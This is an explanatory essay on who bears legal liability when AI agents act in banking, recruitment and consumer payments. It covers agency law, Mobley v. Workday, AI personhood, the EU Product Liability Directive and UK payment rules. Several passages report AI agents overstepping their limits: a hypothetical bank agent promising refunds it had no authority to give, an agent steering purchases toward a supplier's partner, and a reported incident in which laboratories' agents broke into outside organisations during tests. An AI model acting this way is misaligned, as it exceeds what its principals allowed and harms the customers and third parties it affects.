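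A legal agent has actual authority to do what the principal has told him to do, and implied authority to do what he reasonably understands the task to require. In Riedl and Desai's example, a principal wants a document delivered by 10 a.m. for no more than $100. The legal agent may reasonably choose a $95 courier over a $75 postal service with a poor recent record. If he spends $150, he has exceeded his authority and may have to pay the extra $50 himself.

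The AI agent released £8,000, which was within its £10,000 limit, so a court that treated it as a legal agent would find that it had actual authority and attribute the release to the bank. Treating it as a tool leads to the same result. The two approaches can lead to different results when an AI agent does something that nobody authorised. Suppose this AI agent had also written to the customer, "If this turns out to be a scam, we will refund you in full." The bank never gave it permission to promise refunds.

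Under the doctrine of apparent authority, the promise could still bind the bank. The customer would have to show that she reasonably believed the AI agent was authorised to make it, and that her belief came from something the bank had done. She would probably succeed, because the bank had put the system in charge of her payment and let it write to her in the bank's app. She would fail if it had promised her £1 million in compensation, since nobody could reasonably believe that a fraud team would pay that much. If the AI agent were treated as a tool, the bank would have to rely on the law of mistake to avoid the promise, and the outcome would depend much more on what she actually knew.

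The bank could also ratify the promise, which means accepting it afterwards as if the bank had authorised it. If a manager found the promise in the logs and let it stand because it kept customers happy, a court might well treat that as ratification. But a principal can generally ratify only what it knows about, so a bank that never reads its logs is less likely to be bound in this way.

Vicarious liability would help the van buyer most. It makes an employer liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was not careless. If a human analyst had negligently released the payment, and the law recognised a duty to the customer, the bank would be liable however well it had trained him. The literature review in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) includes a 2020 article by the legal scholar Anat Lior, who proposed extending this rule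 to AI by analogy. Under this approach, the van buyer would have to prove that the AI agent handled her payment badly, but not that any person at the bank had been careless. Someone would have to decide what counts as careless for an AI agent, and the obvious comparison is a competent analyst with the same file.

### Why software makes a poor legal agent

Existing law doesn't go that far. The Restatement's definition requires consent, and software can't give it. A comment in the Restatement describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction in ways nobody anticipated. The van buyer can't rely on vicarious liability in England either, because it requires somebody to have committed a wrong. Pinsent Masons reported that the Taskforce's draft began from the premise that an AI system can't itself be legally responsible for harm.

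A legal agent also owes loyalty to the principal. Riedl and Desai imagine an AI agent that looks for an item under $500, finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys the $450 one because the AI agent's supplier has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty, but software owes no such duty, and the conflict of interest is the supplier's. Riedl and Desai see a gap in the usual training of AI models to be helpful, honest and harmless, because it doesn't specify whose interests the model should put first.

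Agency law also disciplines legal agents by making them pay for losses they cause. The man who overspent on the courier owes $50, and he knew beforehand that he might have to pay. An AI agent that overspends owes nothing, so its principal or the person it dealt with bears the loss.

Vicarious liability for the humans involved may still help the van buyer. The bank employs the product team's writer, so if he was careless in telling the AI agent to keep friction low without asking how that would affect fraud checks, the bank is liable as it would be for an analyst's carelessness. The developer's engineers are not the bank's employees, and the bank isn't usually liable for an independent contractor's negligence. An exception covers "non-delegable" duties, which a hospital, for example, can't discharge by hiring a competent contractor. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026),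 the Taskforce's final statement expands on how these duties apply to AI. Even with such a duty, the claimant normally has to show that someone failed to take care.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

A federal case in California avoids the problem of consent by treating the supplier, a company, as the legal agent. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's recruitment software. Every employer turned him down, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*).

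He could do this because US job discrimination law counts "any agent" of an employer as an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but allowed others to continue on the theory that the employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday. She contrasted its software with a spreadsheet that only applies an employer's filter. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules that Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* quotes her warning that distinguishing software from human decision-makers could "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

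The doctrinal difficulty is that a legal agent acts under the principal's control, and employers can't see how Workday's software ranks people. Chang replies that a principal needn't control a legal agent's professional judgement, and still has a right of control even if it never uses it. The employers could cancel the contract, switch off features, audit the results or overrule a rejection.

A firm can do most of that with any software it buys, so those rights alone don't show that Workday is a legal agent. Chang therefore distinguishes tools from legal agents by who makes the decision. A supplier of a searchable database provides a tool, while a supplier whose software rejects applicants before a person sees them is a legal agent. If the software only recommends, he would ask whether recruiters really consider its recommendations or almost always follow them. This test seems sensible, but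 it would make a supplier's legal status depend on how carefully its customers' staff consider the recommendations.

Chang finds support in California's employment regulations of October 2025, which define an agent as anyone who exercises an employer's traditional functions, including through automated decisions. He also counts the plaintiffs' complaint as independent support, but this overstates its independence, since their lawyers were building on the judge's ruling.

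In May 2025 Judge Lin let the age discrimination claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, after Workday disclosed that its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In January 2026 Workday argued that federal age law gives job applicants no claim for unintentional discrimination, as HR Dive reported. The judge disagreed, and in March Workday asked for permission to appeal early. On 22 June Judge Lin granted part of a further motion to dismiss but let claims under California law continue, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. No court has yet decided whether Workday discriminated against anyone, or whether it was in fact the employers' legal agent.

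Under the discrimination statutes, the applicants don't have to prove intent or carelessness for their surviving claims. They have to show that the software disproportionately screened out a protected group, and the defendants can then try to justify the practice. Agency law only determines whom the applicants may sue.

The theory would probably not help the van buyer. No equivalent statute makes a bank's legal agent liable to customers as though it were the bank. The bank also chose the limit, wrote the instructions and runs the AI agent itself, so the developer looks more like a supplier of parts. The comparison with Workday would be closer if the bank had handed the whole queue to an outside company that decided every release.

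### The AI agent as a legal person

A legal system can grant legal personality to anything. The Law Commission's examples include companies, temples in India and a river in New Zealand. It treats personality as a bundle of rights and duties, such as owning property, making contracts and answering claims in court. The bundle can vary, so an AI agent could be required to pay damages without having the right to vote.

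In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, among other options, making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused. Experts in AI, law and other fields replied in an open letter that this would be ethically and legally inappropriate. In October 2020 the Parliament reversed its position and stated that AI systems did not need legal personality. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against granting AI legal personality.

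Academic interest has grown since. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein proposed that some future AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue. They want to reduce the risk of conflict between humans and powerful AI systems with their own goals. A system that can gain by trading with people, and has something to lose, would have a reason to cooperate. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Joel Leibo and colleagues suggested separating the rights and responsibilities that make up personhood, for instance by giving an AI system an identity that courts can sanction without deciding whether it is conscious. That could be useful when an AI agent keeps operating and nobody can find its owner.

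The Law Commission's arguments for giving AI systems legal personality are that it could fill liability gaps, encourage innovation by separating developers from liability, and perhaps give AI systems an incentive to avoid harm. The Commission also raises the objection that an AI system could become a "liability shield" for the people behind it.

In the fraud queue, for example, suppose the bank registers its AI agent as a legal person and gives it £1 million to meet claims. If four payments of £8,000 each were wrongly released every day, successful claims would use up the money in about a month, and later victims would get nothing from it. Parliament could require the agent to carry insurance or hold more capital, but it could just as easily require the bank to insure.

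Deterrence is also doubtful. A fine deters people who want to keep their money, and companies whose owners do. The fraud AI agent was built to clear a queue, and a penalty would change its behaviour only if somebody changed its instructions or its model in response. Salib and Goldstein's argument might work for a system that pursues its own goals over months, but the fraud agent starts afresh with each payment. It is also unclear which entity a court would punish, because several copies may share the day's 2,000 holds and the developer might replace the underlying model before the trial.

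Legal personality wouldn't settle whether the van buyer must prove fault either. The Law Commission asks what reasonable care would mean for a system that is better than a professional at some things and worse at others. Parliament could spare her that argument by making the AI agent strictly liable, but she can already sue the bank, which is solvent, and her difficulty is proving that the bank did something wrong.

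### Legal duties without personality

In *Law-Following AI* (Fordham Law Review, 2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a more limited change. They want developers to design AI agents that refuse to break important laws, even when a principal tells them to. The law would impose duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights or making them legal persons. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents loyal to their principals but unconstrained by the law. An AI agent can't be sent to prison, so it lacks one reason a human employee might have for refusing to falsify accounts.

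The idea fits the Law Commission's investment example well, where the company may escape liability under the present offence because no human knew about the false statements. A law-following AI agent would have a duty not to make them, so investors and regulators could ask whether the agent had broken the law without first finding a guilty mind in the company. Courts would need a test for when an AI agent "knows" that a statement is false, perhaps one that compares the statement with the information the agent had retrieved.

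It would help the van buyer much less. Releasing a payment that a customer has authorised and confirmed is usually lawful, so an AI agent could release it without breaking any law. An AI agent with duties but no assets also can't compensate anyone, so she would still need a rule that made the bank pay. That rule could require proof that the bank was careless in choosing or supervising the AI agent, or it could make the bank liable whenever the AI agent broke one of its duties.

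### Strict liability for the deployer

A legislature could also make deployers strictly liable without deciding whether AI agents are tools, legal agents or anything else. English law imposes strict liability for dangerous animals without treating them as legal persons. Under the Animals Act 1971, the keeper of a tiger is generally liable for the damage it does, even if he took every care.

Blycha and colleagues call strict liability for deployers "a live legal question". They warn that firms might stop using AI agents if they have no practical way to manage or insure the risk. To prevent that, they recommend a system of registration and machine-readable legal limits. Because the system is theirs, they have an interest in the warning, but insurers would want to know what an AI agent was allowed to do before setting a premium.

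Under such a rule, the invented bank would have to repay the nearly £12 million a year that its wrong releases cost, whatever its test records showed. It would therefore have a financial reason to find a better question than "Did you make this payment?" Parliament would still have to define a wrong release. If the definition covered every released payment that turned out to be fraudulent, the bank would also pay when the AI agent asked the right question and the customer lied.

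## The case for making developers and suppliers share the liability

Those who want developers and suppliers to share the liability argue that the party able to prevent a harm most cheaply should bear its cost. If the invented bank had to repay every wrong release, it would have a strong reason to prevent them, but the developer would have hardly any. The developer changed its model to give more weight to a customer's confirmation, and the van buyer then lost £8,000. Supervisors expect a bank to test a bought-in model as best it can, but the bank can't retrain a model it only rents or inspect the inside of it.

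### The cheapest preventer

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). It is closely related to a test for carelessness that Judge Learned Hand wrote as a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. In its modern form, a precaution is worth taking when

*B* < *Δp* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *Δp* is how much it reduces the probability of the harm, and *L* is the loss if the harm happens.

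Suppose a fault in the model could make the bank's AI agent release a large batch of fraudulent payments, at a cost of £5 million. Better testing would cut the chance of this in any year from, say, 3% to 2%, which would reduce the expected annual loss by £50,000 (0.01 × £5 million). The developer could do the testing for £20,000 by adding fraud cases to the checks it already runs before each update. The bank would have to build its own tests from outside the model, which would cost £80,000.

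Suppose a bank would have to spend £80,000 to prevent a £50,000 loss from payments made by an AI agent, while the developer could prevent the same loss with £20,000 of tests. If the bank bears the loss, neither will act, because the bank would spend more than it saved and the developer would save nothing. If the developer bears the loss, it will run the tests, which save £30,000 more than they cost.

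The developer's advantage grows when many banks rent the same model. With forty similar banks, the developer could run one set of tests for £20,000 and save £2 million in expected losses, while the banks would spend £3.2 million testing separately. This advantage applies only to faults in the shared model, not to the sentence about friction, which one bank's product team wrote for one AI agent.

Figures like these aren't available in real disputes. Nobody can say with confidence whether a test cuts the chance of a bad update by one percentage point or a tenth of a point, and in this example the smaller reduction would make even the developer's tests a waste of money.

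### Why a contract might do the same job

The bank could pay the developer to run the tests. For £35,000, the developer would make £15,000 on the work and the bank would be £15,000 better off than if it had carried the risk. Or the developer could charge more and promise an indemnity, meaning it would reimburse the bank for what the bank has to pay others. The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that if bargaining cost nothing, people would agree on the worthwhile precaution whoever the law initially made bear the loss, and the law would affect only who paid for it.

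Lawyers already draft contracts along these lines. When a supplier operates an AI agent for a bank, Mayer Brown advises the bank to specify in the contract what the agent may do and exactly when it must stop and ask a person. For higher-risk uses, the firm suggests that the two sides could agree to give the bank a remedy only for material breaches of these limits, but still require the supplier to report other breaches. The bank would then learn of small failures before they became expensive.

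Many contracts are less generous. The opinion piece in American Banker that criticised the April guidance says supplier contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees. If the invented bank pays £400,000 a year, that is the most the developer can lose, and cutting the probability by one percentage point is worth only £4,000 to it. The cap would have to exceed £2 million, or five years of fees, for this contract alone to justify spending £20,000 on tests. With forty such contracts, the same cut is worth £160,000, so the developer should run the tests anyway. Caps therefore most weaken the developer's incentive to take precautions that only a few clients need. If the contracts also exclude all liability for the model's mistakes, the developer has no liability to reduce with any client.

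A very large bank may be able to negotiate a higher cap, while a small one gets standard terms that the salesperson has no authority to change. Weak bargaining power doesn't fully explain this, because even a developer that could dictate its terms would profit from selling the tests as an extra for almost £50,000. The deal fails when the bank can't check that the developer ran the tests properly, or when negotiating a special term costs more than the £30,000 the two sides could gain. A small bank is more likely to have both problems because it can't insist on an audit and has fewer lawyers to negotiate one.

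The van buyer has no part in this negotiation. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models a similar problem with a user, the provider of an AI agent and an online platform, who all make investments that they can't fully specify in a contract. When the user has a protected right to bring an AI agent onto the platform, the provider gets only part of the benefit of making the agent safer, so it invests too little where the platform or outsiders bear some of the harm. The paper is about when a platform may block an AI agent, not who should compensate a fraud victim, and its simulations illustrate the model without measuring any real market. But the incentive is the same here. The bank and the developer can strike a deal that suits them both and leaves the customer with the loss, unless the law makes one of them take that loss into account.

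### Hsu's proposal

Hsu made a version of this argument to US supervisors in his 2024 speech. He said that accountability at its best "aligns responsibility with capability", but that the companies most able to affect AI's outcomes have limited responsibility for them. His example was Air Canada, which had to compensate Jake Moffatt even though, in Hsu's account, the company running the underlying language model was far better able to fix the chatbot.

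The example is shaky. Moffatt used the airline's chatbot around the time ChatGPT first appeared, so the chatbot may not have run on a large language model. The airline could certainly have corrected the answer about refunds.

Hsu doubted that contracts and lawsuits would solve the general problem, because they had not solved it for earlier networks, platforms and utilities. He proposed borrowing from cloud computing, where providers and customers divide operations, maintenance and security according to the service the customer buys. He suggested three layers for AI: infrastructure, model and application. He added that people would first have to agree on what each layer contains and on the different types of supplier arrangement.

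In the fraud queue, the developer would answer for the model layer, including its updates, and the bank would answer for the application layer, including the instructions and the limit. This split makes each party's duties clear in advance. It is less useful for explaining the van payment, because the update and the product team's sentence both made the AI agent more likely to believe the customer, and knowing who owned each layer doesn't show which of the two changes was decisive.

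One of Hsu's ideas for enforcement avoids that question. He pointed to the UK rules on authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending money. Those rules split the cost of reimbursing the victim equally between the sending and receiving firms. A legislature could require the developer to pay a share too. A fixed share is crude, since a careful developer would pay the same percentage as a careless one, but each would save money by preventing frauds. If forty banks used the model, even a share of a few per cent would make the £20,000 of tests worthwhile.

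### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, holds software makers strictly liable, but only for certain kinds of harm. It replaces a 1985 law and applies to products that companies first sell or put into service after 8 December 2026.

Software counts as a product under the new law, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, sells it under their own name or builds it for their own use. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a French trade-press analysis, points out that this includes a business that sells an AI agent under its own brand. If the invented bank were in the EU, it might be a manufacturer too, because its engineers assembled the AI agent for its own use. The developer would then be the maker of a component. If both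 were liable, a victim could claim the full amount from either and leave them to divide the cost. The developer could avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the design of the bank's overall system, and the sentence about friction would help it prove that.

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. Courts consider the product's foreseeable uses, how any ability to keep learning affects it, and, if it is meant to prevent damage, any failure to do so. A better version released later doesn't by itself make the old one defective.

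Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably arose after they sold the product. They lose that defence if they caused the defect through a software update within their control, which is almost exactly what the developer did to the bank. They also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Developers of language models will surely use this defence, since they can often say that nobody could have predicted a particular response.

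The directive also makes a case easier to prove. If the claimant presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

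A contract can't limit the liability a manufacturer has to an injured person. The 12-month cap in the bank's contract would therefore not reduce what a victim could claim from the developer.

### Lost money is not covered

The van buyer would gain very little from this, even if she and her bank were in the EU, because the directive doesn't cover her loss of £8,000. It compensates people only for death, injury (including medically recognised damage to psychological health), damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data they don't use for professional purposes.

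The adopted text, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), opens with recitals that explain how to read the articles. One states that pure economic loss (lost money without injury or physical damage), discrimination and breaches of privacy should not by themselves trigger liability under the directive. ActuIA also concludes that the directive doesn't cover lost money. Most of what goes wrong when an AI agent works in finance, such as a wrongly refused loan or a misquoted fee, also falls outside it.

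Financial losses do count when they result from damage that the directive covers. If the van buyer developed depression and a doctor diagnosed it, she might be able to claim for treatment and lost wages. She still couldn't claim the £8,000, because losing that money caused her illness rather than resulting from it.

In finance, a claim is most likely to arise from destroyed data. Suppose an AI agent that helps households with their tax returns deletes ten years of family photographs while tidying a folder. The owner could claim the cost of recovering them, unless she had a backup that she could restore for free. She could not claim for any invoices from her small business that were in the same folder.

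Companies can't claim for their own losses either, so the directive gives the bank no new way to recover money from its developer.

Courts and legislators have long been wary of liability for pure economic loss, because one mistake can set off a chain of losses to many people with no obvious end. A wrong share price can mislead thousands of investors its publisher has never heard of. That worry is weaker for bank payments, because the bank knows each customer and the amount of each transfer. A law limited to direct customers and recorded amounts could cover the van buyer without making a developer liable to everyone who later lost money.

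### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive and national law

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, that might have done more for people who lose money. It left the types of damage to national law, so it could have helped with financial losses wherever national law already compensated them. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI system did. The disclosure rule would probably not have applied to the fraud queue, because the EU's AI Act lists credit scoring as high-risk but exempts systems that detect financial fraud.

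The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. The European Parliament argued about it again in October 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people expect the manufacturer to pay. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook.

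The phone charger example supports the Product Liability Directive, which already covers a kitchen fire caused by a faulty charger, more strongly than it supports the AI Liability Directive that the Commission dropped. Kokalari's reply has a larger gap, because the AI Act sets duties and fines but does not entitle victims to damages.

Italy has adopted some similar rules of its own. Under a decree in force since 30 September 2026, people harmed by an AI system can seek disclosure of evidence, rely on a rebuttable presumption of causation, and sue the liability insurer directly, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*.

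The Product Liability Directive also depends on national law, because a directive doesn't normally give people rights against a private company until their country has put it into its own legislation. In September, Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), three lawyers at Reed Smith, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve other countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known public progress.

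Germany has since passed its law as well. German courts will be able to order disclosure from third parties, including suppliers and software providers that the claimant has not sued, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). However, a third party may refuse to reveal its trade secrets, and its failure to disclose creates no presumption that the product was defective. This could matter a great deal with language models, because the developer may regard most of the useful evidence as a trade secret. Ireland, where many technology companies have their European headquarters, had published no draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), although the responsible department had indicated that it would meet the 9 December deadline.

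National versions may also differ in ways that affect who wins. The Finnish and Swedish proposals drop the word "excessive" from the rule about difficulties of proof, which could make the presumption easier to obtain. Lanphear and colleagues doubt that the directive allows this and expect claimants to look for the most favourable country. Finland also plans to keep denying manufacturers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect.

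None of this applies in the UK. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission proposed treating software and AI systems as products under the UK's strict liability rules. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) says the consultation runs until 14 January 2027 and a final report should follow late that year, after which the government will decide whether to legislate. Even if it does, the van buyer could claim for lost money under those rules only if Parliament also extended them beyond injury and damage to property.

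### Supervising the supplier

Financial supervisors can also regulate the most important suppliers directly. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to include certain terms in their technology contracts, such as audit and termination rights for critical services. It also lets the European supervisory authorities designate and oversee critical suppliers. In November 2025 they designated 19, mostly cloud, data and IT companies, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among them. The authorities can inspect a critical supplier, make recommendations, and impose daily penalties if it withholds information.

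The UK has a similar regime for critical third parties. The Treasury can designate suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Regulators can then set rules for them, demand information and, in serious cases, restrict them from supplying financial firms. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had yet to designate any suppliers, more than a year after the regime began.

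Both regimes are mainly about keeping services running. If a cloud company's data centre fails and forty banks can't take payments, supervisors know which company to contact. But a model update could cause the banks' AI agents to accept information with slightly too little checking while every system stays up, and the supplier may see nothing to report. Neither regime compensates customers, and under DORA a financial firm remains fully responsible for its own obligations. Their advantage over a private contract is that a supervisor could question the developer about an update on behalf of all its clients, including those too small to get an answer themselves.

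### Will insurers pay?

Insurance could cover losses that neither the bank nor the developer could afford alone, but some insurers are trying to limit their exposure. American Banker reports that Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, issued optional clauses from 1 January 2026 that exclude generative AI from commercial general liability policies.

AI exclusions in general liability policies matter less to banks than exclusions in professional liability policies would. General liability insurance chiefly covers injury and property damage, so a bank facing claims for lost money would usually turn to its professional liability insurance. In 2025 the US insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broad AI exclusion for that type of policy. Insurers can decide client by client whether to use such clauses, so cover has not necessarily disappeared.

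Insurers have reason to be nervous about models that many banks share. One bad update could produce claims from forty banks in the same week, whereas a burglary at one bank doesn't make a burglary at another more likely.

In 2025 Armilla, a start-up, began selling insurance through Lloyd's of London insurers that pays when an AI system performs worse than it did when the policy began. If the developer's update raised the hypothetical AI agent's error rate from one release in 500 to one in 100, such a policy might pay. It would probably not pay for the four bad releases a day that the bank expected from the start.

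An insurer that pays the bank can usually pursue the developer in the bank's place, which would shift some of the cost to the party that caused it. But the insurer takes over only the rights the bank had, so the 12-month cap still applies.

### When laboratories' own AI agents broke in

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely intruders and published a technical report in August. It also paused some of its training for two weeks. Later in July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency. In August Anthropic announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations. The European Commission is investigating both companies, according to Stanciuc. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since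 suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves.

Both companies acknowledged that the AI agents were theirs, but this is not the same as accepting legal liability for the damage. Blaming a misconfigured test also leaves room for dispute over who was at fault. Suppose a laboratory hires a contractor to build the test environment, the contractor leaves it connected to the internet, and the AI agents enter the systems of an organisation that hired neither of them. The laboratory can blame the contractor's mistake, while the contractor can say that nobody warned it what the model might do with a connection.

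The cheapest-preventer test points to the contractor, which could have closed the connection at very little cost. But the laboratory knew more about what its model could do and could have checked the connection before starting, perhaps just as cheaply. As both developer and deployer, it built the model, chose the task and decided to run the test, so it has no client to blame for reckless use.

Joint liability like that in the Product Liability Directive would let the victim claim from either party, leaving the two to argue afterwards over who should pay. The directive itself wouldn't help a victim like Hugging Face, because it doesn't compensate companies.

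### The deployer chose the use

Developers have a much stronger argument against sharing liability when a bank uses their model. The developer of a general-purpose model may not know whether a client is using it to draft birthday messages or release held payments. The hypothetical bank gave the AI agent access to payments, set the £10,000 limit, told it to keep friction low and decided that checking its work the next morning was soon enough. Mayer Brown gives the example of a customer service agent that is allowed to answer questions about an account but not to waive fees or issue refunds. Someone at the bank has to want such a restriction and know what it should cover.

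The bank can often prevent a loss most cheaply. If having an analyst check every payment to a week-old account cost the bank £5,000 a year and cut the probability of the £5 million loss by the same one percentage point, it would be better value than the developer's £20,000 of tests. Making the developer pay for every wrongly released payment would also remove the bank's reason to be careful. The bank could raise the limit to £50,000 to please its customers and leave the developer to cover the losses. The developer might respond by banning its clients from using the model for payments, or by charging the birthday-message business for the bank's risks.

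This is a good argument against moving the whole loss to the developer, but a weaker one against making the developer share it. Only the developer knew that an update was coming. It could have emailed the bank, which had no easier way to find out. The bank should bear the loss if it had 30 days' notice and carried on without testing, but it is hard to see why it should bear all of it if the developer gave no notice.

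The customer doesn't need to take part in that argument. She can claim from the bank, as far as the law allows, and the bank can try to recover a share from the developer or the supplier of the stale risk score. *Mobley v. Workday* suggests that some claimants may be able to claim directly from a supplier, but only because US discrimination law covers an employer's agents. How much most banks can recover depends on the contract. A legislature could forbid very low liability caps when a supplier knowingly sells an AI agent for use in payments. Some small developers would then stop selling to banks, because one bad update could bankrupt them.

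## Who bears the loss when a customer's own AI agent makes a payment

The AI agent in the van case belonged to the bank. Customers can also have their own AI agents, which shop or pay bills for them. The bank then only receives the instruction. Meta launched one such agent, Muse, in the UK in late November 2026. According to Cyprus Mail's *UK financial watchdog warns tech firms over AI agents offering financial services* (2026), it can renew car insurance, chase refunds and buy things online.

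Suppose Daniel asks his AI agent to buy a washing machine, and it spends £600 of his money. If the purchase goes wrong, the loss could fall on Daniel, his bank, the seller or the company that supplies the agent. The first question in payment law is whether he authorised the payment.

### Authorised and unauthorised payments

Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a customer authorises a payment by consenting to it in the way he agreed with his bank, such as by entering a PIN or using a fingerprint in the bank's app. If he did not consent, the bank must normally refund him by the end of the next business day. It can refuse if he acted fraudulently or, in some cases, if he was grossly negligent with his security details. Gross negligence generally isn't a ground for refusal when someone used those details to buy goods online. The bank must prove that it authenticated the payment,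 and a record that someone used the customer's card or app isn't necessarily enough to prove that he consented.

In the United States, Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic transfers from bank accounts. A transfer is unauthorised if a person other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. A consumer who reports a stolen card within two business days of learning about the theft loses at most $50. The limit rises to $500 for later reports, and a consumer who ignores their statements for over 60 days can lose more. A separate rule limits losses on credit cards to $50.

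This division determines who bears the loss because a bank that sends money without the customer's consent has no right to charge the customer's account for it. If the customer did consent, the bank followed his instructions, and he needs some other rule to get his money back. When people made their own payments, someone who consented usually knew the amount and the seller. But a customer who connects an AI agent to his account in March may not find out what it bought until June.

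Regulation E is also hard to apply to AI agents because it defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation. If Daniel's AI agent is only his tool, he initiated the transfer himself and it was authorised. If the company behind the AI agent initiated it, whether the transfer was authorised depends on what authority he gave that company.

### When the AI agent obeys or misreads the instruction

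In the simplest case, Daniel asks for a particular machine at £600, the AI agent buys it, and he then sees it elsewhere for £450. Under both UK and US law, he authorised the payment and has no claim on his bank. In the UK he can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days of delivery, although he may have to pay to send the machine back. US federal law gives online shoppers no such general right, so an American would depend on the seller's returns policy.

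Now suppose Daniel asked for a machine that fits a 50 cm gap, and the AI agent spent £600 on one that is 60 cm wide. He probably still authorised the payment, because he let the AI agent spend that much and the bank knew nothing about the gap. The seller described the machine correctly, so he has no complaint against it either. The right to cancel would protect him in the UK, but it doesn't cover air travel, so it wouldn't help if the AI agent had bought £600 of flights for the wrong weekend.

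The US rule on mistyped orders probably wouldn't help the customer, because it covers errors a person makes when dealing with a seller's program, and here the customer's AI agent made the error.

That leaves the company that supplies the AI agent. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business that provides a service to a consumer must use reasonable care and skill, and it can't remove that duty in its terms. Daniel would still have to show that the company was careless, the same problem the van buyer had, but with only £600 at stake. If the AI agent was free, the company might also argue that he had no contract for a service.

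### When the AI agent exceeds the customer's limit

If Daniel set a limit of £400 and his AI agent paid £600, who bears the loss depends heavily on where he set the limit. UK rules let a bank and its customer agree spending limits on a card or an app. If Daniel had agreed the £400 limit with his bank and the bank paid £600 anyway, he has a strong claim that he never consented to the payment.

If the customer set the spending limit only in the AI agent's settings, the bank never saw it. He can say that he did not consent to a £600 payment. The bank can reply that the instruction arrived by the agreed procedure, from software he connected to his account. The UK regulations don't clearly resolve this. When a customer lends a card to a relative who overspends, the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against UK financial firms, has sometimes relied on apparent authority, the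 doctrine that can bind a person to what someone acting for him did without his permission. It could do the same for AI agents, but banks base their beliefs about what a relative is allowed to do on ordinary family life, and they have little comparable experience of what customers let AI agents do.

American rules favour the bank more clearly. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, a consumer who gives a family member or co-worker the means to make transfers is fully liable if that person exceeds the authority given, until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. If a court applied this rule to the company behind the AI agent, Daniel would bear the whole £600 loss. The bank could also argue that he benefited from the payment because he now owns a washing machine.

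### When a fraudulent seller deceives the AI agent

In the last case, the AI agent pays £600 to a fake shop and no machine arrives. Daniel's chances of getting the money back depend mainly on how the agent paid.

If the agent paid by UK bank transfer, the rules on authorised push payment fraud may apply. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse most consumers whom fraudsters trick into sending domestic transfers, up to £85,000 and generally within five business days. The firm may deduct up to £100. The van buyer could therefore recover at least £7,900 of her £8,000 without proving her bank was careless, unless the bank showed she had been grossly negligent.

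Daniel's claim is less certain, because the rules are written for a fraudster who deceives the consumer, and this fraudster deceived his AI agent. An ombudsman who saw the AI agent as a tool could reasonably decide that deceiving it counted as deceiving Daniel. He did intend to pay a real shop for a real machine. The case is harder if the bank displayed a scam warning and the AI agent clicked past it. A person who ignores a specific warning may be grossly negligent, but Daniel never saw the warning, and the rules don't specify whether his AI agent's carelessness counts as his.

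Daniel is safer with a credit card. Under section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974, the card company shares the seller's liability for misrepresentation or breach of contract when an item costs more than £100 and no more than £30,000. This applies whether the fake shop deceived Daniel or his AI agent. He could lose this protection if he used the card to top up a wallet controlled by the AI agent's provider, because the card payment would have gone to the wallet instead of the shop. With a debit card, he would rely on chargeback, the card networks' procedure for reversing payments.

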